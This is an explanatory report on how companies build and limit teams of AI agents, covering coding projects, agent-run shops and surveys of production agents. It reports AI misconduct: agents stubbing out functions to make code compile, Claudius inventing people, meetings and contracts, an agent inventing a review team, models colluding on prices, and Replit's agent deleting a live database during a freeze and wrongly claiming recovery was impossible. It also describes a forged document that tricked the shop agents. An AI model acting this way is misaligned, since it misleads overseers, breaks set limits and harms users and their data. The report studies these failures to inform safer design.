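Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could "unpredictably change how subagents behave". Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without dividing up the topic, one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

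The engineers responded mostly by rewriting prompts. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, a format for its report, advice on sources and a clear boundary for its task. Under the lead agent's guidelines for effort, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. The lead agent can still exceed these numbers because they are only instructions.

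Ordinary software saves checkpoints so that an agent can resume after an error instead of starting again. When Anthropic updates the system, it keeps the old version running alongside the new one for a while, because a sudden change could disrupt agents in the middle of a task. Traces help engineers find out why an agent missed something obvious.

The engineers began testing with about 20 questions, enough to reveal large effects. A rise from 30% to 80% means ten more correct answers, but a rise from 80% to 85% means only one more. People also noticed problems that the automated tests had missed, such as a preference for low-quality websites over academic papers.

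Anthropic judges whether the agents reached a good result by a reasonable process. It doesn't prescribe the exact steps, because two runs can take different but equally valid paths. This suits research, where the agents mostly read and a person can check the report before acting on it. An auditor of the refund desk would still want some compulsory steps.

### The bird and the background

The day before Anthropic's account appeared, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against such teams. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines agents copying Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigned the background misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another agent makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

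Showing both agents the original request and the discussion around it would reduce such misunderstandings. But the agents could still choose clashing visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. According to Yan, this happens because every action involves unstated decisions, and agents working in parallel make them differently. Yan therefore recommends using a single agent that works through the task from start to finish, with another model to condense its history if the task is very long.

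The example is invented, and Yan provides no measurements, but Anthropic's engineers largely agreed about coding. They considered teams a poor fit for work where agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and they thought most coding offered less parallel work than research. A lead agent can compare conflicting findings from two searchers, but it has to repair the incompatible code that results when two programmers disagree. At the refund desk, if one agent could promise a replacement while another paid a refund, the customer might get both.

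Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found some uses for teams of agents, which work best when only one agent at a time writes code and the others advise it. In one arrangement, an agent reviews the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Yan does not report how many bugs the reviewer misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

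The reviewer works best if it has not seen Devin's earlier work on the task. This is compatible with Yan's 2025 advice that developers share full traces between agents, because agents that write parts of one program need to make matching decisions, whereas a reviewer may do better without the writer's assumptions. Yan adds that models make worse decisions when their context is long. After the review, Devin uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which objections to act on.

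Devin can also manage "child" Devins, each working on part of a large project. Early manager Devins gave overly detailed instructions without enough context on the code, and wrongly treated the children as if they had all of the manager's context. Yan still regards large groups of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction".

### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first ran its coding agents with as little structure as possible. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which agents of equal standing used a shared file to claim tasks and record their progress. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did only about as much work as two or three.

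Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the project as a whole.

Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, recounts the redesigns that followed:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | They waited for each other and avoided hard tasks |
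| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker delayed everyone, and the plan could not adapt |
| An executor that also planned, with workers | It had too many duties, did workers' jobs itself and declared success too early |
| Planners that can appoint subplanners, with workers | No major redesign needed at the time |

Cursor removed the separate planner because planning everything in advance was too rigid. It also removed the judge, which decided whether another round of work was needed, because agents were reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. It tried an integrator that checked and merged all the workers' output, but hundreds of workers then had to wait for one agent.

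In the last of these designs, a planner is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. Workers do not communicate with each other. The report includes any concerns or departures from the task, so a planner can change its plan without following every step of the worker's progress.

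Cursor used this system to build a web browser with more than a million lines of code in about a week. At its peak, the team made about 1,000 commits, or saved changes, an hour. Cursor had first required every commit to be free of errors, but then a single typing mistake could stop the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate some errors and concluded that the code would need a final clean-up before any release. Lin describes the error rate as small and stable but gives no figure. A manager of such a team could not count on the program working at any given moment.

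The agents also interpreted vague instructions in ways that Cursor had not intended. Cursor asked them to build a browser from scratch, but they used some existing software libraries. Cursor solved this in a later run by naming the forbidden libraries in the instructions. Lin found that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish the job, though both were still requests in a prompt.

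### Tests in place of a manager

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents, with no orchestrator, were assigned to write a compiler for the programming language C. An agent claimed a piece of work by putting a text file named after that piece in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same piece, Git, the software that tracked changes to the code, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' work and deleted the file. A new session then started in a clean environment.

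Locks worked in Carlini's project although they had failed at Cursor, probably because each task had its own lock. An unreleased lock would therefore have blocked only one task. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock, so one agent that didn't release it could hold up the team. Failing tests also gave Carlini's agents a steady supply of specific problems to solve. Neither company tried the other's arrangement with its own models, so this explanation is untested.

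Carlini spent most of the effort on tests because he thought faulty tests would lead agents to solve the wrong problem. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one to work on. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because compiling it was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

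Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that was known to work. The test software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If the kernel failed, the software could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files without anyone assigning the bugs.

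Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. However, it relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, where its own output was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit. The programs it compiled also ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

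Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini was more uneasy, and warned that people may see tests pass and assume the job is done, which is rarely true. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks.

### A script in charge

In a larger project in May 2026, a script set the order of work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

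The agents ran in what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that a model writes a script, which ordinary software then runs to start agents and determine what happens next. Depending on the settings, a person can read and approve the script first. Scripts cannot use the clock or random numbers, so a restarted script repeats the same calls to agents. Anthropic's default guideline is for the model to use fewer than ten agents. Users can request more, but the software limits each run to 1,000. The script makes the order of work predictable, but not what each agent writes.

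For Bun, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner used about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time, at a cost of around $165,000. He monitored the workflows for most of those days and had them changed when something went wrong, so the agents worked with more supervision than one might expect from these numbers.

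About two minutes into the main translation, agents began using Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid these commands. Later, when asked to make every component compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Some of Bun's tests used so much memory and disk space that Sumner had the operating system enforce limits instead of relying on requests to the agents, but the machine still crashed several times.

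Bun's existing tests contain over a million individual checks. Sumner reports that all the tests passed before the new code replaced the old, while Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives a figure of 99.8%. Neither account explains the difference. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the Bun team has since fixed. One arose because Rust removes certain checks from the released version of a program. One of these checks also updated a list, so the update worked in the version for developers but was missing from the released one. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

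### Two versions of one team

Cursor came closest to a controlled comparison in July 2026. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that Cursor gave an old and a new version of its system the same models and the same time limit to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor did not tell the agents which tests it would use to grade them. After four hours, the new system's four runs passed 73% to 85% of the tests, and the old system's runs passed 11% to 77%. All four new runs eventually passed every test.

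In Cursor's new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers back to it. Other agents review the work, and a neutral agent resolves conflicting edits. Cursor had used an agent for merging before, but the new one steps in only when edits conflict, so it does not hold up all the other work.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced over 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused it at just under two hours. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old run also contained three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries, because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work. Yan had predicted this kind of conflict. In another pair of runs, both systems passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908, a difference in the amount of code to maintain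 that test scores alone would not have shown.

The peak rate Lin reports, about 1,000 commits per second, is a poor measure of progress. With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits before Cursor paused it, while the better system made about 970 over the same period.

Cursor changed many parts of the system at once, so the comparison does not show which change helped. It also compares two teams of agents, not a team with a single agent. Cursor had wanted to include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but runs with that model went out of control and Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts. Leaving out these runs makes the new system look steadier in the published results than it was. A company that moves a working team to a newer model may have similar unexpected problems.

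In another Cursor project, one planner distributed 235 problems among a team of agents, which had to speed up programs for NVIDIA's chips. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, reports that the team's code ran 38% faster on average than code optimised by a single agent, and was faster on 149 of the problems. However, the single agent's code used PyTorch, a general-purpose library, while the team wrote specialised code for the chip over three weeks. The gain may have come from the lower-level code or the extra time as well as from teamwork.

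Anthropic has also used a large team of agents for mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written the first such proof, which Anthropic published in September 2026. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can rely on the result even if nobody can predict how the agents will divide the work.

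### What people fixed and what agents chose

| Team | Fixed by people | Chosen by agents | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research | A lead agent, subagents and a citation step | The plan, the number of subagents and the searches | Tests by models and people during development |
| Cognition's coder and reviewer | Only one agent writes | Which objections to act on | The reviewer, then a person |
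| Cursor's browser | Planners do not code, and workers do not confer | The division of work and most of the design | Later repairs by other agents |
| C compiler | The tests and one lock per task | The next task and how to solve it | Test suites and GCC |
| Bun | The order of work and two reviewers per change | How to translate each part | Bun's existing tests and an engineer |

Carlini could run the agents without a set order of work because tests exposed many mistakes, whichever agent made them. Sumner controlled both the order and the tests, and the old code gave the agents a detailed example to copy. These arrangements helped the teams produce useful software, but none of the companies published repeated runs of the same set-up, so their accounts contain little evidence about how much the results would vary from run to run.

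Yan objects that the browser and compiler projects had simple criteria for success, which most real software lacks. This is a strong reason not to treat the compiler as typical, since few projects can find their errors by comparing their output with a finished rival's. The objection applies even more to a refund desk, or to the shop that Anthropic has had agents run, where the right decision often depends on judgement. The nearest equivalent to a test suite there would be a set of old complaints that experienced staff have already settled.

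Programmers can also undo a bad change before release, which is why Cursor could tolerate errors along the way. A refund desk could create a similar chance to correct mistakes by letting agents prepare refunds all day and paying them only after a check each evening, although customers would wait longer.

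## Agents running a shop at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. No test suite could check whether the agent had set a good price. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

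Claudius's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees writing on Slack, the office's chat system. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius kept notes because its context window could not hold the shop's full history.

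### Metal cubes and a blue blazer

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for sensitive items, but it handled money badly. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee's joke made tungsten cubes popular, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

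Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money over the month. According to Anthropic, the steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then priced below cost.

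On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote a note about an invented meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or exactly how Claudius recovered.

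### A manager called Seymour Cash

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a larger business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order.

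Anthropic added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", gave Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. All financial decisions needed Seymour Cash's approval.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

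It is unclear from these figures whether the shop became less generous overall, because Anthropic reports how often it made concessions but not how much they cost. Suppose the shop had given 50 discounts of $4 each and 10 refunds of $20 each in a month, which would cost $400. With a fifth as many discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would rise to $640. If it had started with only 2 refunds, the same changes would reduce the cost from $240 to $160.

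The business as a whole improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. However, Anthropic charts the profit without stating a total, and says the shop still could not make a reliable profit on even its most popular items. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* reports that the firm's seven machines, in the offices of several companies, had taken just over $14,000 in sales, and that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff.

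### Model, procedure or manager?

Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents at overlapping times. The employees who were the shop's customers also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Comparing the two phases therefore can't show how much each change contributed, although other evidence helps a little.

A newer model was probably not enough by itself. Sonnet 4, the first model in the second phase, also ran machines for the Andon Labs report. One of those agents announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. There is no similar evidence about the effect of the later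 move to Sonnet 4.5 alone.

Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic's view is fairly convincing because the procedure addressed the habit that had caused the loss on metal cubes. However, Claudius could follow the procedure only because it also had better tools, and Anthropic did not test the two changes separately.

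The checklist was only an instruction in a prompt. The rule on purchases was harder to break because Claudius had no access to a payment interface and a person had to complete each order. Andon Labs kept a similar safeguard on its machines. When customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, nobody placed the order.

The evidence is weakest for supervision by Cash. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its CEO. Clothius was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work that let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

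A later experiment also found little benefit from appointing a manager. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents building a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups had a CEO, some had prescribed roles, and others were only told to form teams. How the groups were organised made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model greatly affected how well agents combined their code. Newer models merged most of their proposed changes, while two older ones left most of theirs unmerged when 80 agents worked together. Building a game is very different from running a shop, so these results are only weak evidence about what happened in the shop.

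*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the choice between a strong model and a fixed procedure. It simulated 20 vending machines for 180 days, using a real company's sales records. Single agents chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and paid for each visit to refill a machine. The researchers compared them with a program that followed fixed rules, such as restocking every week based on the last 30 days of sales. The agents and the program each started with 40,000 yuan.

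| Manager | Average final assets, in yuan | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 11% |
| Fixed rules | 211,000 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 46% |

The rules beat four of the five models and were much more consistent, even though their 1% variation was measured across three different patterns of random demand, while the models all faced the same one. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in all three of its runs, so a strong enough model can earn more than a good procedure, though less predictably. Shi and colleagues did not test a model that had to follow the rules, which would have been closer to what Anthropic did. Their simulated customers also couldn't haggle, and haggling was Claudius's main weakness.

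### Why the manager made the same mistakes

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent knew or remembered that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and they dropped the plan only when another employee told them about it.

Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and suspects that many of their errors came from training to be helpful. A request that appeals to this tendency in one agent will probably appeal to it in the other. The chance that an unjustified request gets past both is

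$$P(\text{both approve}) = P(\text{Claudius approves}) \times P(\text{Cash approves} \mid \text{Claudius approves}).$$

Suppose each of the two agents, asked separately, would approve 30% of unjustified requests. If their errors were independent, 9% would get past both. If the same arguments always persuaded both agents, Cash would stop none of these requests and 30% would get through. Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. If it approved unjustified requests at the same rate, about 27% would get past both agents. It may have been stricter with those, since some of the requests it approved were presumably reasonable, such as a refund for goods that never arrived.

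Later models still show similar behaviour. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents running the same model independently gave their code branches the same name. Anthropic expects agents with more varied backgrounds to differ more, but still less than people would.

Cash also depended on Claudius for information. Anthropic lent the system to The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried to get goods for free. The newspaper described a forged document in which the company's board suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and everything became free. A different model in Cash's position might have been harder to fool, but it would still have needed a way to check with the real board.

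Claudius and Cash sometimes encouraged each other's worst habits. Anthropic's staff would wake up to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In a deployment with one CEO agent and two operations agents, Andon Labs found that messages between agents were consistently wordier and less professional than messages to customers. In extreme cases, the language became so urgent that agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Yet over several months, no operations agent tried to overrule or bypass the CEO, so disobedience did not cause the hierarchy's poor decisions.

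Some supervision needs no judgement. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported revenue of $2,649.20 so far, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Cash also banned any price with a profit margin below 50%. Ordinary software could do the subtraction correctly and reject every price that broke the margin rule, however persuasive the customer.

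### A store and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store with a three-year lease and a budget of under $100,000, according to SFist (2026). An agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, stocked the store and hired its staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

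In a post on the store's website, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and referring the rest to "the Board". Such accounts are weak evidence of how an agent is supervised. When an Andon Labs founder asked one of the vending agents how it set fair prices, it described a nonexistent team of four people, at least two of whom supposedly reviewed every change, and it supplied their names when he asked.

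The store has done badly as a business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local reporter's account from September that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for it except to advertise Andon Labs. The founders never expected it to make much money, so the losses alone don't prove that Luna managed it worse than a person would have.

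An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on some of Mona's orders, including 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Staff caught these mistakes easily because, unlike Mona, they could see the kitchen.

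Newer models may earn more and still break rules that matter to a company. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email in a simulated contest between vending businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. An owner who looked only at the final balance would have missed the price agreement, which could be illegal between real competitors.

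### Conduct over months

A single shop, like the companies' accounts of their coding teams, provides little evidence of how often a failure will happen. Claudius had one identity crisis in about a month. If such episodes occur randomly at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one in three years to more than five a month. Anthropic could have learned more about Cash's effect by switching it on and off in alternate weeks, or by using it at only some of the machines.

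The months in the office showed how an agent behaves after someone has corrected it. Claudius agreed to abolish discount codes, but they returned a few days later. A benchmark that starts every task afresh would have recorded the agreement as a success but not the codes' return. Nor would it have captured how customers learn from each other what works on the agent, or how a manager's language becomes more extreme as the manager reads its own earlier messages.

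Long simulations can show some of this with repeated runs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending business made up of very simple tasks, and found that performance still often deteriorated over time. In 13 of the 15 *AutoVend* runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. Shi and colleagues caution that demand and stock levels had also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse. Individual mistakes are clearer. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three left. It corrected the requests after the software rejected them, but made the same four impossible requests on day 168.

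One cause of such drift is the way agents store what they have learned. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a project that has run for over a year. It now has 27 agents, using models from several companies, that work together for eight hours a day. After 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. This process keeps the agent's conclusions but often loses the doubts and reasons behind them. For example, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One charity sent a polite and probably automatic rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million people.

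An agent can forget rules in the same way. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Before that reminder, workers could not have relied on the policy to predict what Luna would do.

A refund desk could keep its policy in a file that the agents can read but not rewrite, and have software add the relevant part to every case. It could also check for drift by giving a copy of the deciding agent the same 50 old complaints every week and comparing the decisions. The copy would need the agent's current notes, because a copy without them might pass every time, even if the working agent had drifted.

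## What limits companies place on agents in use

Claudius and Luna set prices and dealt with customers largely at their own discretion. Most companies that use agents give them much less discretion. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers questioned engineers about agents they had built, through interviews with 20 teams and a survey that drew 306 responses. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

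### Ten steps, then a person

Pan and colleagues first sought interviews with large technology companies in their professional network, then with teams in other industries and countries. Two to five researchers spoke to each team for 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers advertised the survey at events for agent developers, through an online course and on social media. Every question was optional, so some results are based on few answers.

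| Question | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person steps in? | At most ten in 68% of systems, fewer than five in 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Do people fix the sequence of tasks? | Yes, in 16 of 20 cases | 20 interviews |
| How do teams check the output? | With people (74%), a model judge (52%) or fixed rules (42%) | 31 survey answers |
| What is the main difficulty? | "Core technical performance" for 38% | 29 survey answers |

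One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order, but it decides how to do each step. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes could not reach live systems. The interviewed teams that used a model to judge answers also used people. Experts checked the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

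Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main difficulty. Their survey is weak evidence for this, because only 11 of 29 respondents (38%) chose the category that includes reliability, and that category also covers speed, scale and computing resources. The interviews support the conclusion better. Several teams said that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, and that they had to rely on expert reviewers because they lacked test cases.

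The sample leaves out most teams whose agents never reached users. The failed projects may have had the same step limits and fixed workflows, so the study can't show that these limits made the others succeed. Few of the interviewed teams were outside the Americas, and some companies don't let their staff give interviews. Most respondents were engineers. Only one respondent (3%) ranked governance as the main difficulty, and compliance officers or customers might have answered differently.

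Surveys from 2026 suggest that companies still restrict agents but doubt how well the restrictions work. Researchers spoke to practitioners in 25 organisations for the OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, published in September, and none of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Most organisations in a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers also limited autonomy, although their use of agents had risen sharply (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). In another survey, 87% of 3,600 decision-makers thought their AI controls needed to work better (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

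Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope. This figure is poor evidence of how much harm agents cause, because an agent that acts out of scope may have read one file too many or deleted a database. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its own agents had exceeded intended limits.

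### Who loosens the limits

Programmers tend to loosen an agent's limits as they get used to it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in.

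Reasons other than growing trust are also possible. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own account, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Some users may have taken a while to choose the setting they preferred all along. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, so the remaining experienced users would be a more trusting group.

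Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, and one from an expert to about 12. A model that read each session judged expertise by how well the person knew the subject of the task, so the difference doesn't show that people grant more autonomy the longer they use an agent.

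Companies may have become stricter during the summer of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among organisations that used autonomous agents, the share that let the agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

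A month is a short time for so many companies to change their policy, and part of the change may come from who answered. The surveys reached different, self-selected groups of readers, with 140 respondents in August. Companies do have a reason to be cautious. Of the August respondents whose organisations tested agents before release, 61% had seen at least one AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

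Agents also seem to face tighter limits once they have real users. In Pan and colleagues' survey, research prototypes took more steps without human intervention than deployed agents did. A company may have to explain an agent's mistake to a customer, while a programmer experimenting alone can usually undo it.

### A freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells an AI programming platform. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything. His instructions also required it to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI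 coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Replit recovered the data, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access that let it delete live data. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a company can prevent a repeat by removing that access, even without knowing the real cause.

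Replit could instead have limited the agent's permissions by giving it a login that could read the live database but not change it, along with a separate copy to work on. The database would then have rejected the deletion, however the agent interpreted Lemkin's instructions. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that Replit responded by separating databases and making it safer to roll back changes. Separation keeps an agent's experiments away from live data, while rollback makes a deletion easier to repair but doesn't prevent it.

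The drawbacks of these protections are that somebody has to transfer finished changes to the live database and the agent can't fix an urgent fault there by itself.

### Limits outside the prompt

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, describes a design with many limits of this kind. It is based on unnamed customers of a service that Microsoft sells, and it presents a generalised example instead of one company's results.

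In the example, employees ask an assistant business questions. An orchestrator checks whether each request is within the assistant's scope and passes it to specialist agents. These agents can query company data, run code and use confidential documents that may inform an answer but must not appear in it. Each agent runs under its own identity, and each session has its own sandbox. Released versions of an agent do not change, so a company knows which version it tested.

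The most basic limit is a list of allowed tools, with software that rejects every other call. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in computer systems and proposes repairs, which engineers then carry out. Another team wrote simplified functions for its agent to call instead of the production tools, so that the agent did not see the details of the live system.

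Separate identities let a database or payment service treat each agent differently. If all the agents used one login, each would have every permission that any of them needed, and nobody could tell from the records which one had acted. One team instead gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found this hard to maintain because the agent could sometimes get around the restrictions when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

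Companies can cap how much money an agent pays out or how much computing it uses. Software has to compare the running total with the cap before the agent's next action, since a monthly bill arrives too late to prevent overspending. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises could not stop excessive spending by agents in real time.

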